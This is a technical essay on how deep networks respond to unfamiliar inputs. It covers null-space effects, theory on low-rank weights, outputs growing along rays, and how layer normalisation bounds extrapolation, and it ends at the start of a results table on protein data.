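The *null space* of a weight matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix turns into zero. It is often very large in the last layer. A ResNet50 passes 2,048 numbers to its final layer, and if that layer returns 200 class scores, there are at least 1,848 independent directions in which those numbers can change without affecting the scores.

In *Don't forget the nullspace!*, Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) describe how classifiers can fail when data from a new domain fall into the null space of the features learned from the training data. They call this *nullspace occupancy*. They found it in multiple networks on five datasets, including rotated digits, the wildlife photographs of TerraIncognita and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. They also report that it helps explain the behaviour of networks trained on poisoned (deliberately tampered with)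 data.

This resembles the explanation by Kang and colleagues, since in both the unfamiliar representations lie outside the directions that training made useful. But Idnani and colleagues studied how well the networks classified the new data, not whether their outputs approached a constant. They consistently improved performance on the new domains by keeping only the part of each intermediate representation that lay along the directions giving the highest training accuracy. This suggests that the discarded part was interfering with classification, which is a different problem from the signal shrinking.

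Such a projection can only remove components, so it cannot restore a signal that has disappeared. Removing components in a layer's exact null space would not change that layer's output, so the improvement suggests that some of the removed components were affecting the output. Suppose a final layer has the weights (1, −0.5), where training shaped the 1 and the −0.5 is left over from the random initialisation. A positive output means the correct class. A familiar representation (1, 0) gives 1. An unfamiliar representation (0.4, 2) gives 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which is wrong. Removing the second component leaves (0.4, 0) and an output of 0.4, which is correct but weaker than usual. The useful signal had shrunk, but the error came from the second component, which was absent from the training data's representations.

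Vectors in the last layer's null space, which the layer maps to zero, pose a different problem for the shrinking explanation, because a network can receive a strong familiar signal with something strange added to it. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2025) point out in *FEVER-OOD* that if the representations of an unfamiliar input and a familiar one differ only along this null space, both inputs get exactly the same *energy score*, a measure of uncertainty computed from the logits. For example, if the last layer uses only the first coordinate, then (1, 0) and (1, 5) produce the same output. The second representation is about five times as long, but only 1/26 of its squared length, or about 4%, lies in the direction the layer uses.

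The share in the top directions can therefore fall because the representation has gained components the layer ignores, even if the useful signal hasn't shrunk. Kang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in part because they also measured the length of Wφ, which excludes such components.

Work on the last layer supports the idea that much of what makes an input unusual never reaches the output. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) used the singular vectors of the final weights to split representations into a "decisive" part, which contributes most to the output, and an "insignificant" part, which contributes least. The insignificant part was better at distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar data, which the researchers explain by saying that training leaves it largely unaffected.

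Earlier layers can also contain useful information that later layers lose. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* challenges the assumption that the representation just before the final layer contains everything needed to classify unfamiliar data. It indicates that representations from earlier layers are often far more useful. This would be expected if losses build up with depth, but also if later layers specialise in the training classes and discard other information without any overall shrinking, so the finding is not specific evidence for the mechanism proposed by Kang and colleagues.

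### When unfamiliar inputs produce stronger signals

An unfamiliar input can line up very well with the directions a network uses. *Adversarial inputs*, which someone has deliberately altered to cause mistakes, are the clearest case. Kang and colleagues altered images of digits with the *fast gradient sign method*, which raises or lowers every pixel by the same small amount, whichever increases the loss. The altered digits were less familiar than the originals according to the researchers' OOD score, but the classifier's predictions were further from the OCS and its representations were larger at every layer.

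The researchers conjecture that the search for harmful changes pushes the representations into closer alignment with the weights. Alignment can greatly increase a change's effect, as in a linear classifier with 784 input pixels, the size of an MNIST image, where every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. If each pixel randomly rises or falls by 0.1, the output typically changes by √784 × 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.06. If every pixel instead moves by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the output, the output falls by 784 × 0.1 × 0.02, or about 1.57. The two altered images are equally far from the original, but the second changes the output 28 times as much.

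Adversarial changes do not always produce large outputs. In this example, an output of 1 would fall to −0.57, which is wrong but closer to zero. Doubling the change to each pixel would take it to −2.14. A weak attack can thus leave a classifier undecided, while a stronger one makes it confidently wrong. Hein and colleagues searched near random noise and found images that their digit classifier labelled with almost complete confidence, which also fits this explanation.

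Kang and colleagues found another exception without searching for harmful changes. Blurring had shrunk the face network's representations and moved its predictions toward the OCS. Adding *impulse noise*, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, instead made the representations grow in the layer they examined and moved the predictions away from the OCS. The researchers are unsure why, but they suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. They found that it predicted higher ages as the noise increased.

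On this reading, the noise resembles the input (3, 0) in the linear example because it contains a large amount of something the network already responds to. But blurring removes wrinkles, so a network that relied mainly on texture should predict that people in blurred portraits are young, not of average age. The network presumably used other cues too, and blurring may have weakened both those that indicate youth and those that indicate age. Adding fine texture without extreme pixel values would be one way to test the texture explanation.

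The effect of a corruption can thus depend on which features the network has learned to detect. Noise weakened the later signals in the CIFAR-10 network but strengthened the signal in the face network. The same applies to uncorrupted pictures of unfamiliar things. *Position*, a critique of common methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that may confidently misclassify an airplane. A picture of an airplane differs from the training data in most respects, but it could still contain a shape or texture that the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs.

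Measurements on natural photographs suggest that growth may be common. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compares feature norms across a range of image models, with and without extra pretraining, and reports that unfamiliar natural images tend to have even larger norms than ImageNet images. These include images from NINCO, a collection of photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. Kang and colleagues tested their ImageNet network on sketches and renditions, which show familiar objects but lack many of the textures of photographs. NINCO instead shows new objects in ordinary photographs, which may be why its images activate learned features so strongly.

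The two studies also measured different quantities. *Mahalanobis++* reports the length of φ itself, whereas Kang and colleagues measured the length of Wφ in their layer-by-layer comparison. A longer representation can produce a weaker signal in the next layer if the extra length lies in directions that contribute little to Wφ. The NINCO result contradicts any general rule that unfamiliar inputs produce shorter representations, but it doesn't show that the models' logits grew.

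## What does theory prove about deep, wide networks off the training distribution?

Experiments show that signals shrink inside trained networks on unfamiliar inputs, and Kang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for this in a simplified setting. They argue that training favours small weights, that small weights make each layer of a deep network respond mainly to one direction, and that a representation with little component in that direction produces a small output. The first two steps build on established theorems. The third depends on an assumption about unfamiliar inputs, and gaps in the proof weaken the conclusion.

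### The simplified network

The network has L layers, ReLU activations and no biases:

f(W; x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W₂ σ(W₁x)) …)

W stands for all the weight matrices. The output f(W; x) is a single number whose sign is the predicted class, and each label y is +1 or −1. The *margin* on an example is y·f(W; x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Training minimises the exponential loss, the sum of exp(−y·f(W; x)) over the training examples, using *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

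Leaving out the biases makes the network *homogeneous*. Multiplying every weight by a positive number a multiplies the output of an L-layer network by a^L, so doubling all the weights of a three-layer network makes its output eight times as large. Doubling the input doubles the output. A long enough input could therefore produce an output of almost any size, so Kang and colleagues consider only inputs of length at most 1. Their theory covers inputs that point in an unfamiliar direction, but not unusually large ones.

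### From training to small weights

The exponential loss never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights reduces the loss further, so the weights grow without limit during training. Their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another, can still converge.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li showed in 2019 what it settles on. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, restate the result as follows. If the total loss falls below 1 at some point, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of this problem:

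minimise ½‖W‖² subject to yᵢ·f(W; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The condition on the loss ensures that every training example is classified correctly, because a single mistake would add at least exp(0) = 1 to the loss. Lyu and Li assumed that the direction converges, and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky later proved that it does.

Finding the smallest weights that give a margin of 1 is the deep-network counterpart of finding the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression. It is also called the maximum-margin problem because, in a homogeneous network, it is equivalent to finding the largest margin that weights of a fixed size can give.

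However, a stationary point may not solve the problem, because some saddle points also satisfy the conditions that calculus imposes on a minimum. Vardi and colleagues give an example with two hidden units and two training inputs, (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), both labelled +1. If one unit initially responds to both inputs and has a positive outgoing weight, while the other responds to neither, gradient flow approaches a network that relies entirely on the first unit. Scaled to a margin of 1, this network's squared weights add up to 8. A network in which each unit responds to a different input can reach the same margin with a sum of about 3.9.

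The two solutions fit the training data with the same margin, but their outputs differ on unfamiliar inputs. For the input (1, 0), the network that gradient flow approaches returns 0, while the network with smaller weights returns about 0.94.

Standard random initialisation produces such a start with a fixed positive probability, and the result still holds if the inputs change slightly. Choosing training inputs that point in nearly opposite directions can make the gap between the two solutions arbitrarily large. Vardi and colleagues found similar failures in networks of three or more layers, using *diagonal* networks, in which each hidden unit receives input from only one unit in the previous layer. Fully connected linear networks, however, always reach the true optimum in this setting.

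### From small weights to few directions

The *stable rank* of a matrix measures how many directions share its strength. If its singular values are s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, the stable rank is

(s₁² + s₂² + …)/s₁²

A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.01, and one whose two singular values are equal has a stable rank of 2. The numerator is the square of the *Frobenius norm*, ‖W‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The stable rank is therefore (‖W‖_F/s₁)². Some papers use "stable rank" for the ratio without the square, so their figures are smaller.

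Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, proved that small weights imply a low stable rank in deep networks. They suppose that a small network with k layers can fit the training data with a margin of at least 1, and that none of its matrices has a Frobenius norm above B. They then consider a deeper network, with L layers, that has the smallest possible weights for this margin. The average of s₁/‖W‖_F over its layers is at least

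(1/√2) · (√2/B)^(k/L) · √(L/(L+1))

The proof compares the optimal network with one made by adding layers that pass the small network's output along unchanged, then rescaling the weights so that no layer is much larger than the others. The optimal network cannot have larger weights than this one, and when the constructed network is very deep, most of its layers only pass a number along, which takes little weight. But the optimal network must turn at least one training input of length at most 1 into an output of size at least 1, so its layers' largest gains s₁ must multiply to at least 1 and therefore average at least 1. If a layer's largest gain is about 1 and its total weight is small, little weight is left for other directions.

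The factor of 1/√2 comes from the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Without biases, a layer needs two units to pass on an output that can have either sign, one for positive values and one for negative values. The layer that does this with the smallest sum of squared weights copies both numbers, which gives it two singular values of 1 and a stable rank of 2. The rank-one matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would also work, because after the ReLU it returns (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged. But its squared weights add up to 4, compared with 2 for the copying layer, so a preference for small weights favours the copying layer.

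If the network instead has to fit positive numbers exactly, one unit per added layer is enough. Timor and colleagues prove a stronger bound for this case, (1/B)^(k/L), which approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. The table compares the two bounds for a small network with three layers and B = 3. Each stable rank is for a layer whose ratio equals the bound on the average.

| Depth L | Labels ±1: average s₁/‖W‖_F at least | Stable rank | Positive targets: average s₁/‖W‖_F at least | Stable rank |
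|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 3.5 | 0.72 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 2.1 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.997 | 1.01 |

Neither bound includes the deep network's width. The deep network must be at least as wide as the small one to contain a copy of it, but extra width doesn't strengthen the guarantee. Kang and colleagues write that both depth and width push the layers toward rank one, but in this proof only depth does. Width matters differently in the theory of infinitely wide networks, where the features barely change during training.

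### The claims about familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Kang and colleagues use these results to compare the two kinds of input. Their Proposition 4.1 is about familiar ones. If every training example has a margin of at least γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average length of the representation f_j at layer j satisfies

E_train‖f_j(W; x)‖ ≥ (1/C₀) · (γ − Õ(√(log(1/δ)/N) + C₁ log m/(Nγ)))

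N is the number of training examples and m is the width. Õ omits constants and slowly growing factors. C₀ limits how much the network can amplify a signal, since each layer's largest gain must be at most C₀^(1/L).

If the remaining layers can multiply a signal by at most 2 and the output for a training example has a size of at least 1, the representation of that example must have a length of at least 0.5. The terms after the minus sign lower this bound to extend it from the training examples to new inputs from the same distribution. They shrink as N grows.

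But depth, which strengthens the rank bound, can make this one useless, because the constant C₁ must be at least C₀^(3L/2), which can grow exponentially with depth. If C₀ is 2, C₁ is at least 32,768 for ten layers and about 1.1 billion for twenty. The bound is informative only when the number of training examples is much larger than C₁ log m, so the twenty-layer network would need billions of them. The version in the paper's appendix has different constants, but they also grow exponentially.

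Theorem 4.1 deals with unfamiliar inputs. It claims that each layer has one favoured direction. Let A_j be the projection onto that direction, so that A_j f_j is the part of the representation that lies along it. If E_OOD‖A_j f_j(W; x)‖ ≤ ε at any layer j, then

E_OOD|f(W; x)| ≲ C₀ · (ε + C₂^(−1/L) · √((L+1)/L))

where C₂ is another constant. In words, if unfamiliar representations have little length along the favoured direction at even one layer, the final output is small, apart from a residual term.

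The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that representations of unfamiliar inputs miss the favoured direction. Kang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because training never optimised the network on such inputs. Random vectors would almost always meet the condition in a wide layer, but representations of real inputs aren't random, and the noisy portraits that strengthened the face network's signal suggest that the condition can fail.

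The process in the theorem also differs from the gradual loss that Kang and colleagues measured. If a layer has exactly rank one, every output is a multiple of one of two fixed vectors, depending on the sign of the signal. An unfamiliar input may lose most of its strength at that layer, but its representation then points in exactly the same direction as that of a familiar input with the same sign. Later layers multiply both by the same factor, so the unfamiliar input loses no more strength relative to the familiar one. A loss that builds up over many layers requires matrices that pass on several directions with different strengths.

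Proposition 4.2 adds a bias b to the final output, because a network without biases can only fall back to zero. It considers the *margin points*, the training examples with the smallest margin, and claims that

b ∝ Σ yᵢ, summed over the margin points

With seven positive margin points and three negative ones, the sum is +4 and the bias favours the positive class. Kang and colleagues conclude that the bias approximates the optimal constant solution (OCS) if the margin points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

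This condition can easily fail. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training scans are healthy, but the ten scans closest to the decision boundary are evenly split. The formula gives a bias of zero, but the best constant output under the exponential loss is ½ ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of positive labels. If "healthy" is the positive label, q is 0.9 and the best constant output is about 1.10 in favour of "healthy".

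### Where the proof falls short

The residual term in Theorem 4.1 does not vanish in deep networks. As L grows, C₂^(−1/L) and √((L+1)/L) both approach 1, so the bound approaches C₀(ε + 1). But the output is at most C₀ even without the theorem, since the input has length at most 1 and the layers together multiply that length by at most C₀. The printed bound is no better than this at any depth, because the residual is an upper limit in the proof on the ratio ‖W‖_F/s₁, which is never below 1.

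If a layer has stable rank r, the part of its matrix outside the top direction has a Frobenius norm of s₁√(r − 1). Part of the problem is that Kang and colleagues include the −1 at first but drop it in the next line. At a stable rank of 1.07, this raises the factor multiplying s₁ from 0.26 to 1.03. With the −1 restored, the residual would shrink to zero as the stable rank approached 1.

For labels of +1 and −1, however, the bound by Timor and colleagues only brings the stable rank down to about 2. Kang and colleagues derive the same bound, including the factor of 1/√2, but then absorb this factor into a constant raised to the power 1/L. A fixed factor can't be absorbed that way, because at 100 layers (1/√2)^(1/100) is 0.997, while the true factor is still 0.707. With the factor kept, √(r − 1) is close to 1, and the bound allows a layer to pass on other directions as strongly as its favoured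 one. The copying layer does this. If we take (1, 0) as its favoured direction, the representation (0, 1) has no component in that direction but still comes through at full length.

The proof also applies a bound on the average over layers to every layer. In a ten-layer network, nine layers with a ratio of 1 and one with a ratio of 0.1 have an average ratio of 0.91, but the layer with a ratio of 0.1 has a stable rank of 100. This error is the easiest to repair, because at least one layer must have a ratio as high as the average, and the argument needs only one layer that blocks the signal. The theorem would then hold for at least one layer instead of all of them.

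The argument has a more serious gap between its first two steps. Gradient flow approaches a stationary point of the small-weights problem, but the rank bound applies to a global optimum. Kang and colleagues include global optimality as a condition in their supporting lemma but leave it out of the theorem. Vardi and colleagues give examples showing that the condition can fail. Timor and colleagues are more careful and say that their results *suggest* a tendency toward low rank in trained classifiers.

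The proof of Proposition 4.2 treats the loss as equal on all margin points, but equal margins in the limit don't guarantee this. For example, outputs of 1,000 and 1,000.7 differ by less than 0.1%, but the exponential loss for the first is about twice that for the second.

The proposition's formula is wrong for a one-layer model that returns wx + b when the training set has three examples. Two have the input 1 and the label +1, and the third has the input −1 and the label −1. All three are margin points, so the formula predicts a bias that grows in the positive direction along with the weights. In fact, w grows without limit while b levels off at ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, which is also the best constant output for two positive labels and one negative label. The idea behind the formula is still right, because the model returns exactly the OCS for the input 0, which carries no signal.

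### What can be saved

The first half of Proposition 4.1 still holds in full. A training example with a large margin must have a representation of at least a certain length at every layer, given a limit on how much the later layers amplify that representation.

The rank bounds by Timor and colleagues also stand, for networks that reach the smallest possible weights. With positive targets, a repaired version of Theorem 4.1 follows from them. Some layer has a stable rank close to 1, and an unfamiliar input whose representation misses that layer's favoured direction produces an output of at most

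B^k · √(r − 1)

Here B^k limits how much the whole network can amplify a signal, and r is the layer's stable rank. This bound goes to zero with depth, but perhaps slowly. A familiar input with a target of 1 or more should produce an output of at least 1, and the bound is lower than that only if the network is deep enough. If a three-layer network with B = 1.5 can fit the data, 29 layers are enough. With B = 3, it takes about 4,800. We may therefore learn something from the theorem about networks of realistic depth when the task is simple, but very little when it is harder.

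For binary classification, the setting Kang and colleagues chose, the result that still holds is weaker. When very deep, the smallest-weight network has an average ratio that corresponds to a stable rank of about 2. Most directions in such a layer must still be weak, since at most two singular values can be as large as the largest. But for the layer to shrink the representation of an unfamiliar input, that representation would have to miss at least two directions rather than one. A stable rank of 2 could also mean one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, in which case the layer passes a tenth of the signal in each of a hundred other directions.

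The theory explains how a trained network's outputs could shrink on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't prove that they do. The evidence that they often shrink comes from measurements inside trained networks.

### Is low rank common in trained networks?

The rank bounds depend on the network being deep, and Timor and colleagues also proved that shallow networks can behave differently. They studied networks with two layers, two hidden units and two outputs, trained with squared error on two examples. The inputs had to be more than 90 but less than 180 degrees apart, and the two target vectors could not be multiples of each other. A network whose first weight matrix has rank one can fit these data, but if gradient flow starts from small weights and reaches zero loss, the first weight matrix it finds always has rank two.

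The reason is that, in a solution with a rank-one first matrix, the two units' weight vectors point in exactly opposite directions and each unit responds to one input. Training pulls each unit's weights toward the input it responds to, and since the inputs are less than 180 degrees apart, the weights never become exactly opposite. Timor and colleagues show that, with a fixed positive probability, they don't come close to it. In an experiment with inputs slightly more than 90 degrees apart, 79 of 288 runs reached a negligible loss, and none of these ended near rank one.

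These networks are tiny, and other shallow networks do develop some low-rank structure. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) summarises 2023 work showing that, in two-layer networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, the first layer's stable rank is below a fixed limit at the end of training. (Leaky ReLU lets a small part of negative values through.) A 2024 result is similar but requires the training data to meet a strict separation condition. A limit on the stable rank is less strict than a stable rank near 1, but it might still be enough to weaken many unfamiliar signals.

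Compression studies provide indirect evidence for larger networks. Timor and colleagues cite several in which replacing the weight matrices with low-rank approximations reduced accuracy only slightly. The discarded directions evidently mattered little for familiar data. That fits the explanation by Kang and colleagues, but it doesn't show how unfamiliar representations interact with the directions that remain.

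Weight decay is another likely cause of low rank, because it favours small weights. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2021) and Tomer Galanti and colleagues (2022) are often cited for a low-rank bias in deep networks, and the Galanti paper links it to weight decay. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) examines the stable rank of very deep networks, including pretrained language models. These models are not homogeneous and their training does not stop at an exact stationary point, but the paper concludes that these departures from the theory have only a mild effect on the observations. This makes it more plausible that the low-rank part of the argument carries over to practical networks, but it does not establish whether unfamiliar text misses the dominant directions.

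### Newer theorems

Recent work approaches low rank from the start of training instead of its end. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study networks whose initial weights are very small. Such a network begins near a saddle point where all the weights are zero. Training makes little progress there until the weights find a direction in which they can grow quickly. In the fastest of these "escape directions", the deeper layers are nearly rank one. For layer ℓ, the share of the squared singular values that lies outside the largest one is at most

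8c/(√ℓ − c)

where c depends on the data and the speed of escape, and ℓ must be greater than c². If c is 1, the limit is 0.89 at layer 100 and about 0.08 at layer 10,000, so the guarantee is very loose at ordinary depths.

Bantzis and colleagues give an example in which the first matrix has rank two and all the later ones have rank one. They connect this to earlier work on very deep networks trained with weight decay, in which almost all layers share the same low rank and only a few near the input and output have a higher rank. If practical networks are similar, unfamiliar inputs should keep most of their signal in the first layers and lose it in later layers, which is roughly what Kang and colleagues measured.

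However, the theorem covers only the first escape. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training then passes a series of further saddle points, and that the network uses more directions after each one. Binary classification seems to require passing at least one of these, because when a layer passes on only non-negative multiples of a single vector, every output has the same sign and the network can't separate the labels +1 and −1.

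In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) call a network *stable* if replacing one training example barely changes its predictions. They prove that a deep ReLU network with the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly is stable if its early layers are stable and the next layer is close to rank one. They also construct an example showing that the network can be unstable without the low-rank layer.

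One step of their proof shows that, in a smallest-weight network, the representation of a training example must have a certain minimum length along the favoured direction of the low-rank layer. If it were shorter along that direction, the later layers would need large weights to restore the signal. This result strengthens the account of familiar inputs, because Proposition 4.1 guarantees only that the representation as a whole is long.

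El Harzli and colleagues' results share some limits with the argument by Kang and colleagues. They assume the low-rank layer, without proving that training produces one, and assume that training finds the smallest possible weights. Even in the most favourable case, with matrices of exactly rank one and a shallow stable part, their bound on the change in predictions contains a factor of order B^(2L), where B again limits the size of the weight matrices in a network that fits the data. For B = 2 and L = 10 layers, that factor is about a million. Their test inputs also come from the same distribution as the training data, so the theorem does not cover unfamiliar inputs.

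## Why do other proofs predict growing outputs far from the data?

Theorem 4.1 of Kang and colleagues covers only inputs of length at most 1. The proofs that predict growing outputs remove this limit. They take an input x and make it longer and longer without changing its direction, like the input (3, 0) in the linear example. These inputs lie on a *ray*, which consists of αx for every positive number α. For an image, moving along the ray multiplies the brightness of every pixel by the same factor.

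### Confidence along a ray

Within each region of inputs, a ReLU network computes a single linear formula plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a

Such a formula is *affine*, so the network is *piecewise affine*. Each region contains the inputs for which the same units are on, where a unit is on if its output is positive. Each region is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

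Hein and colleagues use this convexity in their proof. A ray that leaves a region can't return to it, because a convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A network with N units has at most 2^N regions, so the ray eventually stays in one region, which must therefore extend to infinity.

Let vₖ be row k of V in that last region. The logit of class k at αx is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ. If class m has the largest value of vₖ·x, its probability is

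p_m = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠m} exp(−α(v_m − vₖ)·x + aₖ − a_m))

As α grows, every exponent goes to minus infinity, so p_m approaches 1.

The proof requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region. Two different rows can tie for the largest vₖ·x only for inputs on a flat surface with no volume, so the result holds for almost every ray. The condition fails if every unit in some layer is off throughout an outermost region, because V is then zero and the output depends only on the biases.

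The theorem therefore applies to a weak signal but not to one that disappears completely. In a two-class network, a confidence of 99.9% requires one logit to lead the other by ln 999, or about 6.9. If the lead starts at zero and grows by 1 per unit of input length, the network reaches this confidence at a length of 6.9. If the lead grows by only 0.01 per unit because the direction is unfamiliar, the network reaches it at a length of 690.

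The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks, leaky ReLUs, and the usual pooling layers. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent the effect, because after training it applies a fixed affine function. *Temperature scaling*, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant, only makes the effect appear farther from the data.

Hein and colleagues tested the prediction by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until their classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for the digit classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. This raised the median factor for digits to about 3 × 10¹⁵, but for CIFAR-100 it remained 9.9.

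Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so most of these scaled inputs are not valid images, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. When the researchers clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, the ordinary classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. But clipping also changes the image. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the pixels in uniform noise reach the maximum, so the clipped image is mostly white.

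### How soon does the output become a straight line?

A finite number of regions guarantees that the output along a ray is eventually a straight line, but this could happen very far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly it happens for an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with squared error and tiny steps. Let v be a direction and t the distance from the origin. For any step h > 0, the slope

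(f((t + h)v) − f(tv)) / h

approaches a constant β_v as t grows. It comes within ε of this constant once t is of order 1/ε, so a tenfold increase in distance guarantees a slope about ten times as close to its final value.

The rate comes from the hidden units' biases. A unit with weights w and bias b is on at the point tv if w·v + b/t is positive. Far from the origin, b/t is tiny, so whether the unit is on depends almost entirely on the direction v. For example, a unit with w·v = 0.1 and b = −1 switches on at t = 10 and then stays on. At t = 100, the units with a bias of ±1 that have yet to switch all have w·v between −0.01 and 0.01. The share of units yet to switch falls in proportion to 1/t.

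In experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths, Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the outputs outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation, so the networks generally failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The theorem does not require the output to grow, because the final slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction and can be zero.

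Extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes correct. Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|, two straight lines that meet at zero. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero continues both lines with essentially no error. But this works only if the training data contains every bend. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data covers only three of them, the network won't produce the other forty-seven.

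### Predictions from an infinitely wide network

The theorem by Xu and colleagues uses the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), a measure of similarity between inputs. It multiplies the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights θ:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′)

If Θ(x, x′) is large, a training step that raises the output for x′ also raises it for x. In a finite network this similarity changes during training. With suitably scaled random starting weights, it stays fixed as the width goes to infinity. If such a network trains until it fits the data exactly under squared error, its prediction, averaged over random starts, is

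f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)

The coefficients cᵢ are the numbers that make f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example. In matrix form, with the training inputs in X and their labels in Y, the prediction is Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y. It has the same form as the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression, with Θ(x, xᵢ) in place of x·xᵢ.

In a network with one hidden layer, no biases and a single number as its input, each hidden unit responds either to positive inputs or to negative ones. Up to a constant factor, Θ(x, x′) is therefore xx′ if the two inputs have the same sign and 0 if they have opposite signs. A network trained only on the input 1 with the label 2 returns 2x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Adding the input −1 with the label −2 to the training data makes it return 2x everywhere.

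Xu and colleagues proved a version of this for inputs with d dimensions. If the correct answer is a linear function, 2d examples are enough for perfect extrapolation, with one along each of d perpendicular directions and one along each opposite direction. The network's predictions also converge to the correct linear function as the number of examples grows, provided the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. They found much larger errors when they restricted some input numbers to one sign or held one of them constant. They compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

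A network can also handle a nonlinear problem if its designer builds the nonlinear steps into the architecture. Xu and colleagues used this idea to explain why *graph neural networks*, which apply small networks to the nodes and links of a graph, can work on larger graphs than those in their training data. A shortest-path calculation, for example, repeatedly adds distances and takes a minimum. If the architecture takes the minimum, the small networks only have to learn the additions, which are linear.

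### What one layer normalisation changes

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) uses the same formula to study how large predictions can become. Its first theorem covers infinitely wide, fully connected networks without layer normalisation. The activation function must be one for which multiplying the input by a positive number a multiplies the output by aⁿ, with n above 0.5. For the ReLU, n is 1. The theorem proves that for at least one finite training set, the expected prediction can be arbitrarily large.

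One training example with a non-zero label y₁ is enough to show this. The formula gives

f(tx₁) = y₁ · Θ(tx₁, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁)

In a ReLU network the similarity Θ(tx₁, x₁) grows roughly in proportion to t, so the prediction does too. With more than one training example, positive and negative contributions could cancel. Ziomek and colleagues rule out complete cancellation when every pair of training inputs is less than 90 degrees apart. This condition is plausible for image data, because two images with non-negative pixel values are never more than 90 degrees apart.

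Layer normalisation gives every representation of n numbers the same length, √n. In a finite network with fixed weights, the later layers can amplify this vector only by a limited factor, so the output is bounded if no connection bypasses the normalisation.

That simple argument doesn't establish how large the limit on the outputs is. Ziomek and colleagues show that no single limit holds for all the weight settings that minimise the training loss, because some settings give arbitrarily large outputs for suitable inputs. A limit that depends only on the architecture and the data must therefore account for how training chooses the weights. They provide such a limit for infinitely wide networks by proving that Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C when a fully connected network has a layer normalisation anywhere in it. They extend the result to almost all popular activation functions.

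Their printed formula for the resulting limit contains an error, because it grows with the square root of the largest label. Doubling every label doubles every prediction, so the limit must double as well. Take one training example with the label 4 and a network that normalises right after its first layer. The printed limit is 2, although the network must return 4 for the training input. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality correctly gives

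|f(x)| ≤ max|yᵢ| · √(NC/λ_min)

N is the number of training examples, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities between them. This eigenvalue is small when the kernel barely distinguishes some of the examples. With 1,000 examples and C/λ_min = 100, the limit is about 316 times the largest label. The limit rules out unbounded growth but still allows very large errors.

The prediction also need not settle at the optimal constant solution (OCS). If layer normalisation follows the first layer, the kernel depends only on a quantity similar to the cosine of the angle between the inputs:

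S(x, x′) = (x·x′/d + s²) / √((‖x‖²/d + s²)(‖x′‖²/d + s²))

Here d is the number of input dimensions and s sets the size of the initial biases. As x gets longer, S approaches a value that depends only on the direction of x. With one input dimension, s = 1 and a training input of 3, S approaches 0.95 for large positive inputs and −0.95 for large negative ones. The network's output can therefore level off at a different value in each direction.

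Ziomek and colleagues confirmed the general pattern by fitting small networks to a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with at least one layer normalisation soon levelled off. Where the normalisation was placed made little difference. If the training points are evenly spread along a line that rises from −5 to 5, the OCS under squared error is 0, but a network that levels off near the edges of the data would stay close to −5 on one side and 5 on the other.

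### Proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues also tested whether bounded predictions are more accurate. Their first dataset describes 45,730 protein structures by nine physical and chemical measurements. The label measures how far the atoms are from their positions in a reference structure. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average label of the test set.

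| Method | R² on familiar sizes | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
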